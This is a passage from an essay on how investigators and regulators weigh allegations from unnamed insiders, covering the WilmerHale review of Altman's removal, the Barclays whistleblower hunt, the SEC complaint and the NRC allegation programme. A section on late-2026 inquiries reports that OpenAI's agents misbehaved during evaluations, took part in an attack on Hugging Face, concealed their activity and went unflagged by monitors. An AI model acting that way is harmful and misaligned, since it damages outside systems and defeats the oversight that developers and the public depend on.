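Altman returned under a new board of three: Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to stay from the old board. Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms before choosing WilmerHale to investigate, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*. A special committee of the board hired the firm on 8 December 2023.

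WilmerHale reviewed the events around the removal. It also examined management and governance problems that people had raised with the old board, and others that it found itself. It read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. Sutskever was among those it interviewed.

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which contained something for each side.

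WilmerHale found that the former directors' short public statement accurately described their decision to remove Altman and their reasons for it. It also found that they had acted within their broad discretion and had not expected to destabilise the company. But they had moved quickly, the firm found, without conducting a full inquiry, warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

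A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing he did obliges it to. WilmerHale's conclusion that Altman's conduct did not require his removal therefore doesn't settle whether, or how often, he misled the directors. The summary attributes the crisis to a "loss of trust" but leaves open whether the directors were right to distrust him.

WilmerHale also found that the directors had not removed Altman because they thought OpenAI's products were unsafe or insecure, or because the company was moving too fast. Nor had they acted over its finances or over what it had told customers, business partners and investors. This finding is about the directors' motives and doesn't establish that OpenAI's safety reviews were sound. It also seems slightly inconsistent with the GPT-4 Turbo allegation in Sutskever's memo, though the two can be reconciled if the directors were concerned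 about the alleged lie rather than the model. The list omits statements to the board, which were what the directors had complained about.

The special committee recommended that the board endorse Altman's rehiring. The directors expressed full confidence in him and Brockman, a view Taylor said was unanimous. They had far more evidence than their predecessors, and they had seen the company nearly collapse over an accusation that nobody had put to Altman. They also created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy and enlarged the board.

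OpenAI did not release the full report, as O'Brien and Hadero noted at the time, so outsiders can't tell which of the memo's claims WilmerHale tested, whether it asked Lightcap about Y Combinator or Kwon about the safety review, or what they said. After the board reinstated Altman as a director, Toner and McCauley responded that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". They evidently did not think the investigation had refuted them, and the summary is too short to show whether it had.

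The Washington Post reported that staff had no confidential way to reach the investigators, which raises a different doubt. OpenAI said that many employees cooperated, but both can be true because the people who cooperate openly are mostly those with nothing to fear.

An invented example shows how much confidentiality could matter. Suppose five employees have each seen an executive deceive a colleague. Each has a 10 per cent chance of telling investigators without confidentiality and a 40 per cent chance with it. If they decide independently, investigators would hear from none of them 59 per cent of the time without confidentiality and 8 per cent of the time with it. If investigators initially think the deceit is 50 per cent likely, and nobody would invent it, hearing nothing should lower their estimate to 37 per cent without confidentiality and 7 per cent with it.

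WilmerHale was better placed than an inquiry that relies only on witnesses, because documents can reveal what frightened witnesses do not. But an executive who tells two people different things in private may leave no written record. The new hotline opened too late to help this inquiry.

### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

More came out because of a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024, in which he accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and Musk's lawyers used the events of 2023 to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

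Murati now gave her account under her own name, in recorded testimony under oath. She said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also said he had undermined her and was not always truthful. McCauley testified that small interactions during her time on the board had given her "real doubt" about trusting him, Courthouse News reported.

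Much of Sutskever's memo restated Murati's evidence, so where he relied on her, the memo and her testimony count as one source. Sutskever's own dealings with Altman and the former directors' experiences on the board are separate observations that support the same conclusion. But these witnesses had discussed Altman with one another at length before they removed him, which probably affected how each remembered small incidents.

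Altman testified on 12 May. Asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I believe so", and he acknowledged having heard people call him deceptive, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). OpenAI argued that Musk was suing mainly to damage a competitor to his own AI company. That is a reason to be wary of which incidents his lawyers chose to raise, but it gives less reason to doubt what Murati and the former directors said about those incidents.

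Altman won the case, as Iowa PBS's *What Did We Learn from the Elon Musk-Sam Altman Trial?* (2026) noted. The dispute was over OpenAI's mission and Musk's claims on it, so Altman's victory did not settle whether the directors were right about him in 2023. But after two and a half years, the trial let the public hear the main source of the complaint describe what she had seen.

### Barclays and the author of an anonymous letter

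OpenAI's directors believed their sources too readily. At Barclays, the British bank, the chief executive tried to find out who had accused him. Two regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated him and published their findings.

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2018), a Barclays board member received a letter on 21 June 2016 from "John Q. Public", who claimed to represent a long-standing shareholder. The writer raised personal concerns about a recently hired executive, whom the regulators call Employee A, and questioned how the bank had recruited him and how its chief executive, Jes Staley, had dealt with the same concerns at a previous employer. Three days later the bank's New York office received a similar letter, supposedly from a group of employees.

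Staley thought the first letter was a malicious attack by somebody at his old firm. On 28 June he asked the bank's security department to find out who had written it. The next day senior colleagues, including the heads of compliance and legal, advised him to stop, and he did. He did not try to identify the second letter's author because he recognised that the bank's whistleblowing policy might protect its employees.

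On 8 July the compliance department told him that the allegations about recruitment appeared unsubstantiated. Staley took this to mean that the first letter no longer counted as whistleblowing. He did not ask whether he was right, and three days later he told the security department that he had clearance to resume the search.

Security staff sent the envelope to a colleague in the United States, whose contacts worked out when and where the sender had bought the postage, and what it cost. They then tried to get video footage of the purchase but failed, and by early August the search was over. If a working camera had been in the right place, they might have identified the sender despite the pseudonym.

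The bank's policy allowed compliance staff to unmask an anonymous whistleblower only if they found that the allegations were both false and malicious. "Unsubstantiated" is a much weaker finding, meaning only that investigators have not found enough support. Staley treated it as if it meant false and malicious, and made a decision that belonged to the compliance staff.

In his favour, the policy then covered only employees, and the first letter was supposedly from a shareholder. He also wanted to protect Employee A from what he saw as character assassination. The regulators accepted that he had misunderstood the call of 8 July, and penalised him for a lack of "due skill, care and diligence", not for dishonesty. The letter was partly about him, so he had a conflict of interest and should have kept his distance. He had also overlooked the real possibility that employees had written both letters,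 in which case tracing the first would have exposed the people behind the second.

The FCA fined Staley £321,200 and the PRA fined him £321,230 (*Final Notice*, 2018), after a 30 per cent discount for settling early. Barclays had to report to both regulators every year until the end of 2020 on any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower, according to the Bank of England. The FCA later banned Staley from senior roles in finance over a separate matter.

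The regulators took no position on whether the letters were right about Employee A. Staley believed that some of the historic allegations were correct, and he had prompted the bank to consider hiring Employee A, but compliance staff found nothing improper in the recruitment. The letters may therefore have been right about some of the background and wrong about the misconduct. None of this affected the case against Staley. He ordered the search before the inquiry into the letters was finished, and a bank that hunts for whoever wrote a false letter also frightens people who have true concerns to report.

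### Comparing the inquiries

| | OpenAI's directors, 2023 | WilmerHale, 2023–24 | Barclays' compliance staff, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Three had no job at OpenAI, but Toner was in a dispute with Altman, and Sutskever voted on his own complaint | Outside firm, hired by a board that had come in with Altman's return | Separate department, but in a bank run by a man the letter accused |
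| Protection of sources | Kept their names from Altman and the public | Reportedly gave staff no confidential route | Refused to trace the author, but the chief executive went round them |
| Firsthand witnesses | Murati and Sutskever, but no hearing for Altman | Dozens of interviews | Staley gave the board his account; nobody could question the author |
| Published reasons | One short statement | A summary | None at the time; the regulators later published a detailed account of Staley's conduct |

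OpenAI's directors had excellent access to two insiders and trusted them too far. That kind of mistake can ruin an innocent person or undermine a valid case. Even if every word of the memo was true, the directors could not defend it in public, because they had not collected evidence that didn't depend on Murati. They might have obtained it by spending a couple of weeks with an outside lawyer and copying the company's records before Altman knew of the inquiry. Sutskever's fear that Altman would suppress any inquiry was a reason to secure the records first, but a much weaker reason for not hearing Altman at all.

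WilmerHale had the records, the time and the ability to question almost anyone. Its likely weakness was that the people who had the most to say may also have risked the most by speaking. Gathering more documents and holding more interviews does little to fix that if frightened witnesses stay away. A simpler remedy is for an outside firm to take statements directly, promise not to pass names to its client, and publish how many people used the offer.

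The investigation's independence is harder to judge. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt Taylor or Summers, though he was too far removed to assess the investigation. Neither Taylor nor Summers had sat on the old board or worked for Altman. But OpenAI had already taken Altman back when they hired WilmerHale, and a finding that he had to leave would have reopened a crisis that their appointment had helped to end. Hunton and Rose's paper on how directors treat embarrassing allegations would be useful here if its data could be trusted. The committee could have reduced the doubt by agreeing in advance to publish whatever the firm found.

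Barclays had a sound rule against tracing anonymous authors, and its compliance staff applied it. The rule failed because the security department, which had received an order on 29 June to stop, accepted the chief executive's word on 11 July that he had clearance. Requiring written approval from compliance would have caught the misunderstanding within a day. The same safeguard would be worth having at an AI developer, where the security staff who investigate leaks may also handle safety reports, as OpenAI's did before the dismissals of October 2026.

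The FCA's notice shows that a detailed account can leave witnesses unnamed, although companies often give witnesses' privacy as a reason for publishing little. The notice gives the dates of the letters, who advised Staley and what he did next, and it quotes his reasons, but it doesn't name Employee A or the colleagues who warned Staley. OpenAI could publish WilmerHale's findings on each of the memo's claims in much the same form. It would have to leave out more, since readers already know most of the people involved, but it could at least say which claims the firm checked and which it confirmed.

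## How public bodies have handled unnamed insiders

OpenAI's board and Barclays investigated their own companies, and WilmerHale worked for its client. Regulators and legislatures are usually more independent, and some can compel evidence. But unnamed insiders at AI developers have prompted many official letters and hardly any published findings. Older cases outside AI are more useful for judging procedure, because later records and trials showed who was right.

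### The 2024 complaint to the SEC

In June 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers filed complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and on 1 July their representatives wrote to its chair, Gary Gensler. The representatives acted for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, so the public doesn't even know how many there were.

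The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's exit and employment agreements broke SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the SEC. They objected to terms that required staff to give up the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips and to get the company's consent before speaking to federal authorities. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over a similar waiver of rewards.

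The insiders who complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements attached copies, so their anonymity hardly matters. The SEC could compare those copies with OpenAI's own, or ask any former employee who had signed one. More than 500 people may have signed, according to a blog post cited in AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. The remaining question was mostly legal, whether the wording impeded reports to the SEC. The SEC could not tell from the agreements whether any OpenAI model was dangerous.

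Congress responded within weeks. Senator Chuck Grassley's office received the letter from the whistleblowers and passed it to the press. His staff spoke to OpenAI's twice in July, and on 1 August Grassley (2024) asked Sam Altman three things:

- whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms
- how many employees since 2023 had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them
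- how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023, and how they had ended

Grassley wanted answers by 15 August, but he was then the senior minority member of the Budget Committee and could not compel a reply on his own. The second question was a good test of how the agreements worked in practice, though an answer of "none" could have meant either that nobody had anything to report or that nobody dared to ask.

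Five other senators, led by Brian Schatz, had written to Altman in July. Whistleblower Network News links their letter to the SEC complaint and to employees' warnings in the Washington Post that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its latest model.

No outcome of the SEC complaint is public. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. AIWI's later account of the case mentions no disclosed action either. The SEC normally keeps investigations confidential and can close one without announcing it, so the lack of a public outcome is weak evidence about the complaint's merits.

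Enforcement has also become less likely. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, reports that the SEC now gives this rule less priority. The SEC has not abandoned it, however. The retailer Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000 over agreements signed by 148 former employees, which Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* calls a significant decrease from many earlier penalties. At the same $1,000 per agreement, OpenAI would pay $500,000 for 500 signed agreements.

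In May 2024, before the complaint, OpenAI had already promised to drop the non-disparagement clauses and release most former staff from them. It did so mainly because Daniel Kokotajlo had spoken under his own name about his lost equity and Vox had published documents showing the terms. The complaint did more to get Congress interested, and it probably contributed to the whistleblower bill that Grassley introduced the next year.

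### Official actions credited to anonymous disclosures

AIWI writes that anonymous disclosures about AI companies "had documented consequences". For several of its examples, the documents show only that an official acted after an article appeared.

When the SEC decides who has earned a reward, it has to determine whether a tip helped cause the result or only came before it. In an order that became final in April 2026, it distinguished a tip that had led it to open an investigation from information that arrived later, which was required to have contributed significantly to the result (SEC, 2026). The same distinction helps with AIWI's cases.

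| Anonymous disclosure | Official action that followed | Likely connection |
|---|---|---|
| Former xAI and X staff on sexual images, February 2026 | French police raid | Preceded it |
| xAI workers on requests for child abuse material, September 2025 | Criminal and regulatory inquiries in several countries | Preceded them, and may have contributed |
| xAI staff on changes to the chatbot Grok's instructions, 2025 | Turkey's block on Grok | Little or none |
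| Meta's internal chatbot policy, August 2025 | Senate investigation and a letter from 44 state attorneys general | Caused both |
| The same Meta policy | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Probably contributed |
| OpenAI testers on shortened safety tests, April 2025 | "Congressional scrutiny" | Unclear, because AIWI identifies no particular inquiry |

The French case shows that timing can be misleading. Prosecutors opened their investigation in January 2025, after complaints about the algorithm of X, the social network that xAI owned. They had already widened it to cover Grok when the Washington Post published the former employees' accounts on 2 February 2026. Police searched X's Paris offices the next day, too soon for prosecutors to have planned the search in response to the article. The accounts may have helped investigators afterwards, as AIWI suggests, but AIWI cites no official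 record of that.

Users publicly posted the sexualised images that Grok produced around the end of 2025, so regulators did not need insiders to discover them. The workers' earlier accounts could still matter in an investigation. If managers had heard about such requests months before, they would find it harder to argue that the problem was unforeseeable. Turkey likewise acted on public posts in which Grok had insulted its president.

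The link between the leak and official action is much stronger at Meta. Senator Josh Hawley announced his investigation the day after Reuters published its article, and he asked Meta for drafts of the policy the article described. The attorneys general referred to the policy in their letter. The FTC's September 2025 inquiry covered seven companies, and by then parents had also sued chatbot makers over their children's deaths, so the leak was probably one of several reasons for the inquiry.

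Because Meta had confirmed the document was authentic, officials could quote it and ask who had approved it. A description of a company's culture, even from thirty people, is a weaker basis for demanding records.

In OpenAI's case, the senators' letter of July 2024 is a better example of influence than the one AIWI gives, because the senators wrote within weeks of the employees' warnings and asked about the same subject. Some influence may remain hidden, since officials protecting an informant will avoid saying that the informant prompted an inquiry.

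### Inquiries in late 2026

The congressional inquiries into the Hugging Face attack have rested mainly on published evidence. Hawley opened one in September 2026 with a letter to Altman that gave OpenAI until 1 October to produce documents. He relied on METR's assessment for the scale of the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. He also claimed that OpenAI had known its agents were misbehaving and let the evaluations continue, though METR had not determined when OpenAI found out.

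That week, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), an Associated Press story in Business Standard, suggests that lawmakers were also responding to a named insider, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic.

Representative Greg Casar has come closest to relying on unnamed staff. In August, he and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security failures. On 2 September, Casar's office (2026) announced that he found OpenAI's reply insufficient, partly because the company had not released its logs. In their October letter, he and his colleagues cited a New York Times report of the two employees' earlier warnings about monitoring and, Constantin reports, pointed out that OpenAI had not mentioned them in its August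 reply.

The lawmakers heard this allegation second-hand and used it to press OpenAI for answers, which takes much less evidence than making a finding. OpenAI provided some support for the allegation on the day of their letter. It said that when it replayed the records of the attack through its new monitors, they raised an alarm at a point more than 30 hours before the breach. That suggests better monitoring could have given useful warning, but it doesn't show that such monitors were available in July or that executives had ignored anyone.

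Press reports have prompted other demands. *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting*, from Richard Blumenthal's office, cites New York Times reporting about how the agents concealed their activity. The three dismissed researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, have made things easier for lawmakers by putting their names to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which addresses three of OpenAI's oversight bodies. Congress can therefore cite and question the researchers.

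California's suit against OpenAI also begins with the Hugging Face attack, which the company and METR had documented. The FTC generally keeps its investigations private, so outsiders can't tell whether unnamed staff have contributed to its current inquiry into AI developers.

Democrats will gain subpoena power when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what members plan to investigate. Its entries for late November are mostly about Nvidia and its chief executive, so AI safety will have to compete for the committees' time.

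### The complaint about the Ukraine call

On 12 August 2019 a US intelligence official filed a complaint with Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community. The official alleged that President Donald Trump had used his office to seek Ukraine's help in the 2020 election, notably in a call with President Volodymyr Zelensky on 25 July. Atkinson knew who the official was, but the public did not.

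The official had not witnessed most of the events but had heard about them from more than half a dozen other officials, whom the unclassified part of the complaint did not name. The official found their accounts believable because, in almost every case, several people had described the same events consistently.

Atkinson had 14 days to decide whether the complaint raised an "urgent concern" and appeared credible. In his letter of 26 August to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, he wrote that the official had authorised access to the relevant information and knew the subject well. His preliminary review had also found other information supporting the allegation. He saw some signs that the official was politically biased in favour of a rival candidate, but they did not change his conclusion that the complaint appeared credible.

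He did not obtain the White House's record of the call because he thought that getting it would take too long and that he could judge whether the complaint appeared credible without it. On the same day, though, he asked the White House to preserve its records. This was a sensible approach to a preliminary decision, because the evidence most likely to settle the matter would survive until somebody had the authority and time to read it.

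Maguire did not forward the complaint to Congress within the usual seven days. Justice Department lawyers had advised that it did not meet the legal definition of "urgent concern", partly because the president is not a member of the intelligence community. Atkinson told the House Intelligence Committee on 9 September that the complaint existed. The White House released a memorandum of the call on 25 September, and the committee published the complaint the next day.

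Trump and his supporters then claimed that Atkinson, the inspector general, had quietly dropped a rule requiring firsthand knowledge. They had some basis for suspicion, because an older information sheet from his office had said it needed "reliable, first-hand information" to find a concern credible, and the office had revised its forms that summer. But the office explained on 30 September that the law did not require the person complaining to have firsthand knowledge. The official had in any case used the old form, and had ticked both the box for direct knowledge and the box for information from other people.

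The call memorandum confirmed the main allegation about the call, that Trump had asked Zelensky to look into Joe Biden, a likely opponent, and to speak with Trump's personal lawyer, Rudy Giuliani, and the attorney general. Officials who had listened to the call later testified about it under oath. The White House also acknowledged that staff had stored the record in a more restricted computer system, as the complaint alleged. The complainant seems to have been wrong about some details. The complaint said that a State Department official, Ulrich Brechbuhl, was on the call, but the department denied it.

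The records could not settle whether Trump's conduct justified removing him. The House impeached him in December 2019, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. By then some politicians and websites had published a name that they claimed was the whistleblower's. That April, Trump dismissed Atkinson, who had received the complaint, even though Atkinson had handled it properly.

### Tyler Shultz's question about Theranos

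Theranos, a start-up in California, claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Tyler Shultz, who worked there, became worried about its proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends a laboratory samples and checks whether it gets the right results. Laboratories must test these samples the same way they test patients' samples. Shultz believed Theranos tested some patients' blood on its own Edison machines but reported proficiency results from ordinary commercial analysers.

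In March 2014 he wrote to New York State's health department, which ran one of the testing programmes, under the alias Colin Ramirez. He described the practice without naming the company and asked whether it was allowed. As John Carreyrou recounts in *Bad Blood* (2018), Stephanie Shulman, who ran the department's laboratory programme, replied that it would be "a form of PT cheating" and would break state and federal rules. She told him how to report the laboratory, and he made an anonymous complaint.

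Shulman could answer Shultz's first message without deciding whether to believe him, because he was asking about the rules. Shultz learned from her reply that his worry was worth reporting. A different reply might have spared an innocent laboratory an accusation. Her reply could not establish what Theranos had done, because that required somebody to visit the laboratory.

In September 2015, about eighteen months after Shultz's inquiry, another former Theranos employee, Erika Cheung, wrote under her own name to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates laboratories. CMS inspectors arrived later that month and returned in November. In January 2016 the agency announced that deficiencies at the laboratory posed "immediate jeopardy" to patients. The danger it identified involved a blood-clotting test, not the proficiency samples that Shultz had asked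 about. Theranos later voided or corrected tens of thousands of results, and CMS moved to ban the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, from running a laboratory.

Cheung's signature may not explain the response to her complaint, because she also wrote to the agency with direct authority over the laboratory, and by then the Wall Street Journal was investigating the company with Shultz as a confidential source. The Food and Drug Administration had also begun its own inspection in August. An AI insider would do well to combine Shultz's and Cheung's approaches by first asking a regulator what the rules require and then sending the evidence to the body that can inspect.

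### A false accusation and Operation Midland

In November 2014 London's Metropolitan Police opened Operation Midland, an inquiry based on the claims of a man the public knew only as "Nick". He said that politicians and senior military and intelligence figures had abused him as a child and murdered three boys. The police knew his name, so his report was confidential. It was also firsthand and detailed.

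In December a senior detective told reporters he considered Nick's account "credible and true", before the police had established that any of the murders had happened. In March 2015 officers searched the homes of Lord Bramall, a former head of the armed forces, and Harvey Proctor, a former member of Parliament. They also searched homes belonging to the family of Lord Brittan, a former home secretary who had died in January.

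The allegations were false. Police closed the inquiry in March 2016 without charging anyone. Sir Richard Henriques, a retired judge who reviewed it, identified 43 failings and concluded that officers had misled the judge who granted the search warrants by saying that Nick's account was consistent, when it had changed. In 2019 a jury convicted Nick, whose real name was Carl Beech, of perverting the course of justice and fraud, and he received an 18-year sentence.

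The inquiry cost roughly £2.5 million. The force also paid Proctor about £900,000 in compensation and legal costs, and it compensated Brittan's widow and Bramall. Proctor had lost his job and his home. Brittan had died with the accusation unresolved, and Bramall's wife died before the police cleared her husband.

The police had good reason to investigate an allegation of murder, but they went wrong by declaring it true and searching homes before they had dealt with its weaknesses. Beech's claim to have seen everything himself made his account more persuasive without making it true. The police could question him as often as they liked, so keeping his name from the public mattered less than the lack of evidence from other sources.

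### How the nuclear regulator handles allegations

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a permanent system for reports like these. Its staff handle 170 to 270 a year about reactors, their suppliers and other users of nuclear material. They call each report an allegation, meaning an unverified claim of impropriety or inadequacy. One allegation may contain several concerns, which staff assess separately.

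A report goes through five stages:

1. A worker tells an inspector at the plant, calls a hotline or writes in, with or without a name. A coordinator logs the concerns.
2. An allegation review board meets, normally within 30 days and sooner if the danger is urgent. It includes managers and technical specialists, with investigators and lawyers where needed.
3. The board judges how serious each concern would be for safety if it were true.
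4. It chooses how to check the concern. NRC inspectors can examine the plant, the agency's investigators can look into deliberate wrongdoing, or the NRC can ask the operator to investigate and report back.
5. Staff evaluate the results and write to the reporter with their conclusions, if they know how to reach them.

Asking the operator to investigate a concern uses fewer of the regulator's resources, but it lets the company check itself. US Nuclear Regulatory Commission policy therefore weighs against referring a concern to the operator if doing so could reveal who reported it, or if the managers who would investigate are the ones accused. When the agency does refer a concern, its staff still have to judge whether the operator's inquiry was independent and thorough enough.

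The NRC limits who may learn the name of someone who reports a concern, but it may have to disclose the name to deal with an urgent danger or obey a court. A worker who complains of retaliation also has to accept that her employer will learn who she is, because nobody can investigate why a company dismissed her without discussing her.

#### How many concerns the NRC confirms

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* shows that the agency substantiated about 22 per cent of concerns about reactors and 47 per cent of those about nuclear materials over the five years to 2024. In 2024 alone the shares were 18 and 39 per cent, but some of the materials concerns were still open. These figures are not quite comparable with NAVEX's rates for company hotlines, because the agency counts individual concerns and receives many that only a specialist can assess.

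The NRC's figures also don't show how often anonymous reporters are right, because the NRC doesn't break down the rates by source. Anonymous reports are among the rarest it receives. Companies reported 48 per cent of the concerns about deliberate wrongdoing in 2024, and a company that reports its own employee has usually found some evidence first, so these cases could raise the overall rate.

Outsiders can follow individual sites in tables that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates every month. At Columbia Generating Station in Washington State, workers and other onsite sources sent 11 allegations in 2022 and 13 in 2023. The commission's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received* lists one substantiated allegation received in 2022 and four received in 2023, counting all outside sources. The number of reports can evidently stay about the same while the number that prove correct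 changes a lot.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withholds counts of reported concerns for most small companies that handle nuclear material, because a small workforce makes it easier to identify whoever raised a concern. An AI regulator would face the same problem if it published a count for a safety team of seven people.

#### St. Lucie and Quad Cities

St. Lucie in Florida was one of two power stations that stood out in 2024. Allegations from onsite sources there rose from 4 to 20 in a year. Ten of the concerns were that managers discouraged staff from reporting safety problems, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls a "chilling effect". Only about 4 per cent of the allegations were anonymous.

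One NRC inspection team interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, and concluded that they felt free to speak. A second team, led by a specialist, then interviewed about 75 people in the operations department, where many of the complaints had come from. It found that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to take nuclear safety concerns to their own superiors. The NRC would have missed this problem if it had stopped after the first 12 interviews. However, it closed all six concerns about discrimination at the plant without substantiating them.

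At the Quad Cities nuclear plant in Illinois, allegations rose from 3 to 11. One person complained anonymously that staff were afraid to speak, but the message was too vague for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to evaluate. In late 2024, inspectors held interviews and focus groups with 179 workers and found that they were comfortable raising concerns. That counts against the anonymous claim for the site as a whole, although people on one small team could still have been afraid to speak.

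The anonymous message at Quad Cities added little work for the NRC because the agency was already monitoring the site and regularly carries out such inspections. The message also did not lead to a public accusation against a manager. Operation Midland did far more harm because the police searched homes and endorsed the accuser before they had adequately checked the allegations.

### What an AI regulator could copy

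Much of the nuclear programme needs no nuclear expertise, so an AI regulator could copy it. The regulator could log each claim separately, have a small board meet to consider it within 30 days, and tell the reporter how the case ended. It could also prohibit referring a claim to the developer when the accused manager would handle it. Publishing a table of how many claims it confirmed would start to provide the missing data on AI insiders, provided it combined the figures for small developers so that nobody could identify their staff.

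In the invented case, a review board would probably treat an altered biology score as a serious safety concern and possible wrongdoing, so it would send its own investigators for the results files instead of asking the developer to investigate. If the complaint were that one team had too little time to document a test, the board might ask the developer about it first and request the records behind its answer.

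Thirty days may be too slow for AI, because a developer could release the model in the meantime. A company that has published a model's weights can't recall every copy, whereas nuclear regulators can order a reactor to shut down. An AI board would need a way to meet within a day or two when an insider reports a danger in a model about to be released.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) inspection system is harder to copy for AI. The NRC stations resident inspectors at operating nuclear plants, who know the site and can check a concern during their normal work without revealing that anyone complained. No US regulator has inspectors stationed with an AI developer's testing team. The outside assessors whom OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to admit come closest, but they depend on the company's consent, and at OpenAI some of them can't freely take confidential reports.

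Nuclear inspectors can also check a report against detailed technical rules. If a worker says that a pump failed its test, inspectors may be able to look up the required flow, how often to test and what to do after a failure in the operating licence. An AI engineer who says that a model "failed" a dangerous-capability test may be applying a threshold that the company wrote and can revise. SB 53 helps a little, because it holds large developers to their own frameworks, but an inspector would have little to enforce if a framework were vague.

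A regulator can have inspectors and rules and still fail to act on a violation. At the Millstone nuclear station in Connecticut, the operator moved hot fuel into a storage pool faster than its safety documents allowed. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff knew about the practice for years but did not treat it as a violation until an engineer, George Galatis, pressed the issue in the 1990s. An AI regulator with access to every test result would still need staff who could recognise a serious departure from the rules, and managers willing to act when an insider pointed it out.
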